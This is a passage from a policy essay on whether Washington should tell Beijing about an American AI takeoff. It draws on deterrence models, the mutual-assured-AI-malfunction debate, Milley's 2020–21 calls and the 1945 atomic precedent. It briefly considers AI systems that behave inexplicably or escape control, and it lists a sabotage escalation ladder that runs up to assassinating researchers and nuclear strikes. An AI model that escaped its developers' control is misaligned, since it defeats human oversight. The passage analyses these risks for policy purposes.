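The larger problem is political. A notice about the pace of research gives information about the race, and the leader would mostly be the one sending it, so the arrangement would no longer benefit both sides equally. R Street could then fairly say that the talks had drifted from their purpose. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) supports a move in that direction and calls for the dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and consider slowing development. That policy is defensible, but it requires the bargaining that an accident line was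 meant to avoid.

A smaller change would cover the doubtful case. Washington could tell Beijing that an American system had behaved in ways its developer could not explain, that the company had contained it, and that an update would follow if this changed. Such a notice concerns a shared danger and reveals little about how fast American AI is advancing. Chinese analysts would still wonder why the Americans had reported a safely contained system, and might conclude that it was unusually powerful. They would have less reason to suspect this if such notices were common.

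The governments could also copy the optional clauses in the nuclear agreements. A goodwill clause would let a president report a takeoff through the channel without claiming there had been an accident. A right to ask questions, like the one in the 1971 agreement, is riskier for the side with a secret. If Beijing asked whether any American company had automated most of its research, Washington would have to admit it, lie or refuse to answer, and Beijing would learn a good deal from a refusal.

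### The habit of talking

The other reply is that regular contact is useful whatever the line officially covers. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Elmgren and Koh propose exchanges between emergencies, so that staff know the procedure and the line works when they need it. Xiao would start smaller, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, and build a fuller crisis mechanism later.

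In the hypothetical case, the habit would most help officials interpret what they heard. A Chinese official who had spent a year reviewing small incidents with Americans would know what to ask when news of a takeoff came. EconoTimes cites a similar argument by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

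But technical staff don't decide whether to attack or race. Washington and Moscow kept the risk reduction centres separate from the leaders' hotline for that reason. News of a takeoff would have to reach Xi and his closest advisers, no matter how well Chinese and American experts got on.

The habit of reporting could also do harm if China misunderstood the channel's purpose. Suppose American officials reported minor faults every month during a takeoff, and Beijing later learned of the takeoff. The officials would have kept to the agreement, but Chinese leaders might well conclude that the notices were meant to keep them calm. Washington can limit that danger by stating when the channel opens that it does not cover what American systems can do, and by repeating this often enough that Beijing does not take a lack of warnings as evidence that no breakthrough is under way.

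## Would a warned rival be more likely to attack?

China would probably be more likely to attack if it learned of an American AI takeoff than if it knew nothing. The risk would rise from a low level, and China would be much more likely to hack or quietly sabotage American data centres than to fire missiles at them. A warning would change what Chinese leaders believe about American AI, and perhaps what they expect Washington to do with it, but attacking a nuclear power would remain almost as dangerous as before, and that danger is the main reason to expect peace.

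### Why a coming shift in power can cause war

War is wasteful, so two governments that could both foresee how a war would end would do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why reasonable leaders fight anyway. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff. Another is that a government may be unable to commit itself to a deal both sides would prefer to war.

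A state whose power is growing has trouble making believable promises about how it will act later. Suppose the United States and China could settle their disputes today on terms that both find tolerable. After a takeoff, the United States might be able to demand much more. Its president could sincerely promise not to, but the promise would hold only as long as keeping it suited whoever was in office. China might therefore prefer fighting now, at poor odds, to depending on American goodwill later, even if neither government is aggressive or mistaken.

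Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the size and speed of a shift in power affect whether it leads to war. A rising state can keep the peace by giving the declining state generous terms while the declining state is still strong enough to insist on them. If power shifts gradually, a modest concession each year makes up for the loss. But if it shifts a long way at once, the declining state may stand to lose more than the rising state could give it today, in which case no offer is large enough. American presidents had decades to adjust to China's economic growth, whereas Chinese leaders might have only months to adjust to an AI takeoff.

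Fearon's point about hidden strength also applies here. Rendall and colleagues cite his article when they warn that AI makes the balance of power so hard to judge that both sides could enter a war expecting to win. One side might enter the confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems.

Secrecy doesn't stop power from shifting. It only keeps China from reacting while the secret holds.

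### A simple condition for an attack

A short formula helps to separate what a warning would change from what it wouldn't. China attacks if

*b* × *V* × (*p* − *q*) > *C*

where

- *b* is how likely China thinks it is that the takeoff is real
- *V* is the value to China of staying secure
- *p* is China's chance of staying secure if it attacks
- *q* is its chance of staying secure if it waits
- *C* is the cost of attacking, including American retaliation.

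Attacking raises China's chance of staying secure from *q* to *p* if the takeoff is real, and gains it nothing if it isn't. The left side is therefore China's expected gain from attacking. The right side is what China loses by attacking, whether or not the takeoff is real.

Suppose *V* is 100, *C* is 15, *p* is 0.3 and *q* starts at 0.05. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the quantities. While Washington stays silent, *b* is 0.3, because Chinese analysts have read the public evidence and suspect a breakthrough.

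| Situation | *b* | *q* | Expected gain | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence that holds | 0.3 | 0.05 | 7.5 | No |
| Bare disclosure | 0.9 | 0.05 | 22.5 | Yes |
| Disclosure with commitments that China believes | 0.9 | 0.15 | 13.5 | No |
| Silence, then a leak that destroys trust | 0.9 | 0 | 27 | Yes |

Bare disclosure leads to an attack because it convinces China of the danger and offers nothing to reduce it. When commitments put *q* at 0.15, Chinese leaders still think they will probably lose their security if they wait, but attacking no longer improves their chances enough to be worthwhile. Any *q* above about 0.13 would prevent the attack. Patell and Guest hope measures of restraint will have this effect.

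That leaves the president two options, silence and disclosure with commitments. Silence leads to an attack if the secret leaks. Disclosure with commitments leads to one if China believes in the takeoff but not in the promises, since *q* then stays at 0.05 and the gain is 22.5 again. In this example, the safer choice depends only on whether a leak is more likely than disbelief. If the chance of a leak is 50% and the chance of disbelief is 30%, disclosure is safer. A leak becomes more likely with every month of silence, while the chance of disbelief depends largely on how much China can check.

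A leak does less harm if it comes after an attack has stopped being useful. Even with trust gone and *q* at zero, China would no longer attack once *p* had fallen below about 0.17, which might happen if the company spread its work over many sites. Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate only after winning relies on this. But an early warning reaches Beijing while an attack could still work.

The result is also very sensitive to *C*, the cost to China of attacking. If *C* is 30 instead of 15, China doesn't attack in any of the four situations. China needs much less provocation to hack a data centre than to bomb one, but the pattern is the same as before. For a hacking campaign, *C* might be only 2, and China's chance of staying secure might be 0.1. China would then still hold back under silence, where the gain is 1.5, but bare disclosure would raise the gain to 4.5 and a leak to 9. If China believed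 the commitments, waiting would be safer than hacking.

In the formula, China has only two choices, but in practice it could also try to catch up by stealing the system. Katzke and Futerman think a rival that cannot steal is more likely to use force. That counts against the otherwise sensible advice to secure the model before telling anyone. Katzke and Futerman add that moving the work to one heavily guarded site would leave it more exposed to a single strike. Dispersing the data centres as well as guarding them would reduce that risk, but it would take far longer than a few weeks.

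### Which state would attack

A RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines the same calculation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four main variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable. The power shift and the prospect of conflict both affect *q*, since a state that expects to fight eventually will be less hopeful about waiting.

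According to the study, a state is most likely to attack if its leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect it to come quickly and the first state's lead to last. Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who briefs politicians about powerful AI, because the leaders who take it most seriously may be the most willing to use force. He had in mind advisers briefing their own governments, but the dilemma is more serious for a president warning a rival.

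RAND's overall judgment, that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, is more reassuring. RAND also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. In the hypothetical case, the United States would hold the monopoly. Chinese leaders who heard about the takeoff might therefore worry more about an imminent American strike on their data centres than about whether to strike American ones. An American promise not to attack Chinese laboratories could matter as much to them as a promise about their nuclear forces.

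Exercises provide some evidence that beliefs affect how aggressively people respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought it would give the first state a lasting edge favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Katzke and Futerman cite a separate war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a game don't risk their own cities, so these results are better evidence of which beliefs are dangerous than of how often real leaders would act on them.

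A United States warned of a Chinese breakthrough might well be more likely to attack than a China warned of an American one. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government rehearse how and in what circumstances it might halt a Chinese AGI programme. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the paper and had worked on national security in the Obama administration, included strikes on Chinese data centres among the measures to consider. Wilkins (2026) soon brought the idea to a wider public in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes also wanted officials to weigh the risk that strikes would lead to general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it reckless to bomb data centres over what they might do in future.

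The CNAS report also recommends diplomatic channels with China to discuss the possible arrival of AGI. Each recommendation can be prudent on its own, but a Chinese official deciding whether to tell Washington about a breakthrough would have to consider that Americans had publicly discussed bombing such a project.

### Disbelief, feasibility and nuclear risk

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) give several reasons to doubt that either country would attack. One is that superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers who have no experience of it and see no concrete evidence of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This makes preventive war less likely, but it also leads governments to underestimate the danger of a system escaping control.

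A warning would have to overcome that disbelief to be useful. If Beijing thinks the message is a bluff, it won't attack, but it also won't prepare for an escaped system or join in safety research. Any evidence that convinces Chinese leaders will give them reason both to cooperate and to consider force, so Washington needs to have its commitments ready before its envoy presents that evidence.

An attack might also fail. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether hackers could stop a rival's programme. Missiles could destroy buildings, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But the American industry is spread over a continent, and Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using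 nuclear weapons. Even after a successful raid, the American company would still have copies of its model and staff who knew how to build it. China would have delayed the American programme by some months and made an enemy of a country that could rebuild it.

The risk of nuclear war is the strongest restraint, though Rendall and colleagues don't think it is absolute. They point out that the United States accepted that risk in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But the crisis is also a little encouraging, because John F. Kennedy's advisers offered him an air strike on the Soviet missiles and he chose a naval blockade instead, then made a deal with Moscow. A frightened Chinese leadership could likewise look for ways to apply pressure without attacking.

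Taiwan is the obvious place for China to put pressure on the United States. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a blockade could slow American AI without an attack on American territory. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that attacks on AI facilities in the United States would seem much less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun. A president who can choose the date should not announce a takeoff during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait.

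A warning could also cause a war that nobody had decided to start. Rendall and colleagues note that a state that feared a disarming first strike could be quick to launch its weapons in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified. They also think that weaker states that are losing ground might want to hand nuclear decisions to machines, and recall the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating a retaliatory launch. China could react to news of a takeoff by dispersing its missiles, raising their alert level or giving commanders more authority to fire. These would be sensible defensive steps, but they would make a false alarm more dangerous.

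All of this assumes that China sees AI as a threat to its nuclear deterrent. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all. Fearon, who developed the best-known theory of why power shifts cause war, doubts that it would. If Chinese generals agree with him that countermeasures would protect their missiles, they might put *q* at 0.25 instead of 0.05. The gain from attacking would then be only 4.5, even if they fully believed in the takeoff, which makes Fearon's argument one of the better reasons to think this power shift might not cause war.

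### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Other writers expect sabotage and want to use the threat of it to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in 2025. They argue that great powers will disable a rival's project before it gains sole possession of superintelligence, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Since every government can foresee this sabotage, they argue, none should dare to make an open bid for dominance.

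MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Under MAIM, however, states act before the danger arrives instead of retaliating afterwards. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, so that limited attacks warn the racing state of worse to come. Delaney lists the possible steps for a Chinese campaign, drawing on the original proposal and adding some ideas of his own:

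1. cyberattacks on data centres and on the training of new models
2. sabotage that is hard to trace, such as paying American criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections
3. assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. conventional missile strikes on data centres and power supplies
5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across much of the continent.

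He thinks China is far less likely to use the later steps than the earlier ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, single out "intelligence recursion", by which they mean fully autonomous AI research, as the activity most worth deterring. If a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were building the next generation by themselves, they write, disruption "would clearly be warranted". An American envoy who reported that this was happening in the United States, and offered nothing else, would be announcing that the country had crossed their threshold for disruption. In the hypothetical case, though, the system does most of the research, and people still do some of it. Washington would have a last chance to speak before crossing that threshold, and could offer not to cross it.

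#### Whether anyone would know when to strike

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, since a government knows when a nuclear weapon has hit it. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM has no such trigger. AI progresses in small steps, and a company could add chips and enlarge its training runs without giving a rival an obvious moment to act. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues fear instead that each side would watch the other obsessively, misread what it sees and attack too soon. They call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

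Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without precise limits. The United States has suggested that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. They also expect early sabotage to make a state's limits clear to its opponent. Sabotage may communicate those limits over several years of skirmishing, but relying on it is risky during a takeoff that lasts months.

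A warning from Washington would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, because Chinese leaders would no longer have to infer what was happening from satellite pictures and intercepted messages. But it would also remove the uncertainty that might have kept them from ordering a justified attack. Barnett and Scher describe a similar trade-off in security, since projects open enough for rival governments to watch must still keep terrorists out.

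#### Whether sabotage would work

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether the threat would deter anyone. A determined state might race anyway, because an attack would do it too little harm. The RAND critics argue that a country would lose about as much by giving up its programme as by having a rival wreck it, so it may as well try. Abecassis also thinks a takeoff could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could then block their attack.

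Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the industry is exposed. Advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily bury them, most laboratories have lax security, and a few broken links in the chip supply chain could delay a programme for months or years. They say most forecasts allow months or years between autonomous research and superintelligence. They also argue that the threat would be useful even against a state that carried on regardless, since that state would have to spend money and time protecting its project.

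This exchange leaves China's chance of success, *p*, very uncertain, and the formula's result depends a good deal on it. An attacker that could reliably delay the American programme for a year would have a much higher *p* than one that could cause only minor disruption. But delay helps China only if it uses the time to catch up or to make a deal.

#### Whether the threat makes war more likely

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage. The RAND critics say such threats are coercive and would commit both countries to starting a war under ambiguous conditions. Erica Lonergan (2025) is more dismissive, and in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* gives MAIM as an example of technologists' hype about AI's effect on deterrence.

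Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They add that agreed steps, regular talks and inspections would at least bring some order to it. They are right that a frightened government might attack whether or not anyone had named the strategy. But a government that adopts sabotage as its policy draws up plans, chooses targets and plants malicious code in advance, and those preparations make an attack easier to order. If American agencies found the code, they might treat it as the first stage of a war.

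Delaney estimates that MAIM has about a 25% chance of working as its supporters predict. He multiplies three probabilities: a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that, if so, China will act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down.

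The first two numbers matter most for a warning. Together they imply a 42% chance of serious Chinese interference at some point on the way to superintelligence. If a warning raised China's expectation of disempowerment from 70% to 90%, the chance would rise to 54%. These figures rest on one analyst's guesses, and the 90% is only an illustration. Delaney's estimate and RAND's low probability of war could both be right, because Delaney counts hacking and deniable sabotage as well as armed attack.

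#### Reassurance and protection instead of threats

Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Because he doubts that promises would be enough, he also wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its data centres, and to prepare the rest of society to withstand disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race. In the formula, a promise that China believes raises *q* and a harder target lowers *p*, and either change makes an attack less attractive.

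Hendrycks and Khoja object to hardening, which they think a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Their concern makes most sense before any disclosure, when China would have to guess why the Americans were suddenly moving their chips underground. If an envoy had already explained the takeoff and offered inspections, the construction would look less like preparation for a breakout. But China would need inspections more, since it would be losing its ability to stop the project by force.

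Mazarr is optimistic because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small advances. He reports that most Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a moment of sudden strategic defeat. He accepts that a single, profound threshold could change this. A dramatic message from an American president would come close to creating such a threshold, so the wording matters. An envoy could truthfully say that research has sped up sharply, that nobody yet knows how far this will go, and that new discoveries won't change the military balance until factories and armed forces have put them to use.

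### General Milley's calls to Beijing

General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, twice had to calm General Li Zuocheng, head of the Chinese military's joint staff, at the end of Donald Trump's first term. Milley telephoned Li on 30 October 2020. According to *Peril* (2021), by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, US intelligence suggested that China thought the Americans were preparing to attack, partly because of military exercises in the South China Sea. Milley told Li that the US government was stable and had no plans to attack, and that he would call ahead if that changed.

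Milley and Li spoke again on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd supporting Trump stormed the US Capitol. Milley repeated that the government was steady. Woodward and Costa report that Li remained unusually rattled.

When the book revealed the calls, Trump suggested they amounted to treason. Milley told a Senate committee in September 2021 that he had coordinated both calls with the defence secretary's staff. He said he was certain Trump had not intended to attack China, and that it was his job to convey this.

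The calls show that Chinese leaders can suspect an American attack when none is planned, and that a senior officer can reach his counterpart quickly to deny it. No war followed, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether it had considered acting on its fears, so we can't tell whether the reassurance made a difference.

Milley also had an easier message to deliver. He was trying to persuade Li that the United States wasn't about to attack, and within days China could see that it hadn't. An envoy reporting a takeoff would be confirming that American power was about to grow, then asking China to trust the United States with that power for years. Milley was dealing with fear of an imminent strike, the motive for a preemptive attack. The greater danger in a takeoff is a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, and a reassuring phone call does little to reduce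 that danger.

Part of the message would still resemble Milley's. Chinese generals who heard about a takeoff would immediately want to know whether American forces were preparing to use the new system against them. The president could say that they were not, keep bombers and submarines to their normal routines, and cancel any exercise near China that might suggest otherwise. China could check much of that by satellite and radar within the week.

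## Would disclosure calm the race or speed it up?

A U.S. warning would probably make China put more effort into AI, but China couldn't gain much speed in the first few months because it has too few advanced chips. The greater danger in those months is that Chinese developers would cut safety work, which they could do without more chips. If China made the discovery and warned the United States, the United States could speed up much more quickly.

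### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability from a fixed range and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works as intended. If the system fails, every team gets nothing, according to a summary of the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

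The last quantity, enmity (*e*), measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. For two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

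| What the teams know | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The danger increases most when teams learn their own strength. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to have a chance of winning, so its stronger rival has to skimp too. But in the hypothetical case, each country already knows roughly how good its own AI is, so disclosure would move them from the second row towards the third. In this two-team version, that move makes no difference at full enmity and reduces the danger at lower enmity.

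These are averages, and the effect in a particular race depends on the gap. At full enmity, if both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the gap between the two capabilities. A leader with a capability of 0.9 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.45, which leaves a 55% chance of disaster. Once both teams know both capabilities, that chance falls to 20% if the rival is at 0.1 but rises to 90% if the rival is at 0.8.

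In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find the same split in a model where better performance improves a state's odds but doesn't guarantee victory. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead when they discover they are close. They also find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. A takeoff fits that description if a few months' lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage.

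The size of the gap also affects what the weaker side does. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models states that decide whether to use a new technology before they have learned to make it safe. The laggard holds back unless it catches up, though a capable laggard may go ahead while still behind if the two states are bitter adversaries.

These results favour telling China about a breakthrough if the American lead is large and staying silent if it is small. But a one-way warning would provide only part of the benefit, because the leader in the Armstrong model takes more care when it learns that its rival is far behind, and the United States would learn nothing about China by sending one. It would have to ask China for information in return or rely on its own intelligence.

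A warning that stressed the technology's danger might not slow China either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a serious mistake normally gives players a reason to wait, but that they may race as though the risk did not exist if the winner gains a large advantage and a catastrophe would hit everyone. A state that stays behind gives up that advantage and still suffers if the winner's system fails.

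### When talk can prevent a race

Other models are about fear of a rival's intentions. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, describe a race that can start even though almost nobody wants one. Two states decide at the same moment whether to acquire new weapons. Arming costs *c*, and each state knows this cost only for itself. A state that arms alone gains *g*, and a state that stays unarmed while the other arms loses *d*. If *p* is the probability that the other state arms, arming is worthwhile when

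*c* < *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *g*

Suppose *d* is 10, *g* is 0.5, and *c* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. About 6% of states have a cost below 0.5 and arm whatever the other does. The remaining 94% would prefer that neither state armed. But a state with a cost of 1 will also arm if it faces a 6% risk that its rival is armed. That raises the risk to 11%, so states with slightly higher costs arm too, and after about a dozen such steps every state arms.

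Baliga and Sjöström then let the two states exchange messages before they decide whether to arm. They show that if few enough states are determined to arm, the probability of a race can fall close to zero, even though the messages are neither binding nor verifiable. States that are fairly inclined to arm reveal it in their messages. The others no longer have to fear that a peaceful message comes from one of them, which breaks the chain. The most hostile states still send peaceful messages, so a reassured state will occasionally be wrong. Talk also fails if neither side expects the other to take it seriously.

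The models give different answers because they deal with different kinds of ignorance. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman take hostility as given and vary how much teams know about ability. Baliga and Sjöström assume that both states are equally able and vary how much they know about motives. A message about a takeoff would give China information about both ability and motives. News that American AI is pulling ahead could alarm Beijing, while the accompanying assurances could calm it.

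Talk also can't help much if each side would race whatever the other did. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view of AI in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that racing is against a country's own interest and makes its opponents more likely to race. If they are right, the two governments are more like Baliga and Sjöström's frightened states than players in a prisoner's dilemma.

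There is some evidence for this. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and less control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that American actors have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They also cite Washington's decision to let some advanced Nvidia chips go to China as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently raced, though the new chip restrictions of November 2026 weaken that point.

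But in Baliga and Sjöström's model, the two states talk before either has armed. In the hypothetical case, the United States already has the system, so it is too late to promise not to build it. Talk could still affect whether China starts an all-out programme and whether the United States develops its system further.

### The atomic bomb, 1944–1945

The United States and Britain faced a similar choice during the Second World War, when they were building the atomic bomb without telling the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany. Several people who knew about the project thought this secrecy was a mistake.

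The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British scientists working with the Americans on the atomic bomb. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb eventually. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before the bomb was ready, without sharing technical details, and to propose talks on international control. He hoped that telling an ally early would create some trust, and he thought that a bomb revealed only once it was finished would look like a threat.

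Bohr's meeting with Churchill on 16 May 1944 went badly. Roosevelt was friendlier on 26 August, and Bohr left thinking that the president favoured an approach to Moscow. But in September, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two leaders signed a note rejecting the idea of telling the world about the bomb to reach an agreement on controlling it. They also ordered inquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

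The question came up again after Harry Truman became president in April 1945. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, chaired the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb. At its meeting on 31 May, General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, suggested inviting two Soviet scientists to the first test. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, objected that Stalin would then ask to join the project. The committee preferred to produce bombs as fast as possible while trying to improve relations with Moscow.

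On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, submitted a report arguing for more openness. They thought secrecy would protect the American lead for a few years at most, and they predicted that an arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". They also thought a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries distrust any American proposal to control nuclear weapons, so they recommended showing the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island.

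In a less familiar passage, however, the Franck Report says that if the government saw little chance of an international agreement, even an early demonstration of the bomb might be against American interests, because postponing it would also postpone the nuclear arms race. The report's argument for disclosure depended on having a realistic agreement to propose.

The Interim Committee's scientific advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on Japan, but they wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the work first. On 21 June the committee accepted part of this advice. It recommended that Truman tell Stalin, if a suitable moment arose at the coming conference in Potsdam, that the United States was working on the weapon and expected to use it against Japan. Truman should also mention future talks on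 control but decline to give details.

On 24 July 1945, eight days after the first successful test of an atomic bomb, Truman told Stalin at the end of a session of the Potsdam Conference that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He didn't say it was atomic, and he didn't propose talks. By Truman's account, Stalin replied that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan.

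Stalin already knew about the project. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, had separately passed secrets to Soviet intelligence, and in June Fuchs had handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union had been running its own project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov since 1943, but it was small and short of uranium.

After Hiroshima, Stalin gave the Soviet bomb project the highest priority. On 20 August 1945 he put it under a special committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. The committee had sweeping powers to take the people and materials it needed. In August 1949 Kurchatov's team tested a bomb copied closely from the American design.

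Stimson, who had earlier doubted that the United States could share control of the bomb with a police state, now wanted to approach the Soviet Union directly. In a memorandum to Truman on 11 September 1945, he warned that Soviet distrust would grow if the Americans kept negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He suggested offering to stop improving the weapon and lock away the existing bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union also agreed to stop. Truman's cabinet split over the idea ten days later. The government eventually took the matter to the United Nations, where talks stalled in 1946 over inspections, the Soviet veto and when the United States would give up its bombs.

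### What the atomic case shows

Truman gained very little from his remark to Stalin at Potsdam. He told Stalin nothing important that Stalin didn't already know, and he made no commitments that Stalin could test.

The timing of the Soviet effort also suggests that knowledge alone doesn't always set off an all-out race. Stalin had received intelligence about the American project for years, but he made the Soviet project a top priority only after the bomb destroyed Hiroshima. The end of the war also freed people and materials, so the bombing can't explain the whole change. Still, it seems to have affected Stalin more than the intelligence reports had. A private message about a takeoff would fall between the two, because it would come from the American president but wouldn't destroy anything.

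It is impossible to know whether Bohr's proposal would have prevented the arms race, because nobody tried it. Stalin had started his own bomb project before Bohr spoke to Roosevelt or Churchill, and there is little reason to think he would have let foreign inspectors into Soviet laboratories. Approaching Stalin earlier and more frankly might have improved the 1946 talks, or he might have thought it was a trick.

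It is also conjecture that telling Stalin about the bomb in 1944 would have helped him build one much sooner. His scientists needed uranium, factories and reactors, and a message would have supplied none of them. Even with the stolen design and top priority in the Soviet economy, they took four years. If the United States warned China, China would still know less about the American system than Stalin knew about the bomb, unless its spies had done equally well. It would also be short of chips, as the Soviets were short of uranium.

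### How much computing power China could gather

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI studied one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used this to estimate how much power the chips inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips those were.

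They estimate the campus's capacity at about 81,000 H100 equivalents, a unit based on an older Nvidia chip, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world by this measure, and the top of the range is about an eighth. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records had about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024, so Horinger is now where the leading site was a little over two years ago.

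China couldn't fix a shortage of computing power within months by building new data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), buildings at the Horinger campus have taken about two years on average to go from the start of work on the shell to full operation. One more building was due to open in December 2026 and another in early 2028, when the campus would have computing power equivalent to about 141,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

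Beijing could gain much more by pooling chips that companies already own. By the end of March 2026 Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, each with roughly three quarters of the computing power of an H100. Together they would provide about 690,000 H100 equivalents, or 60% of Colossus 2's computing power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have also ended up in China. Colossus 2 uses about 0.95 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, so the Nvidia chips might equal one and a half such sites if they were as efficient, though many are probably older and less efficient.

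The comparison between Horinger and Colossus 2 understates what China could do in an emergency. Its government might assemble more computing power across several sites than Colossus 2 has, although the American company in the hypothetical case could also have more than one site. Epoch AI may also have missed some Chinese capacity, since its database of AI data centres covers only about 44% of the world's AI computing power.

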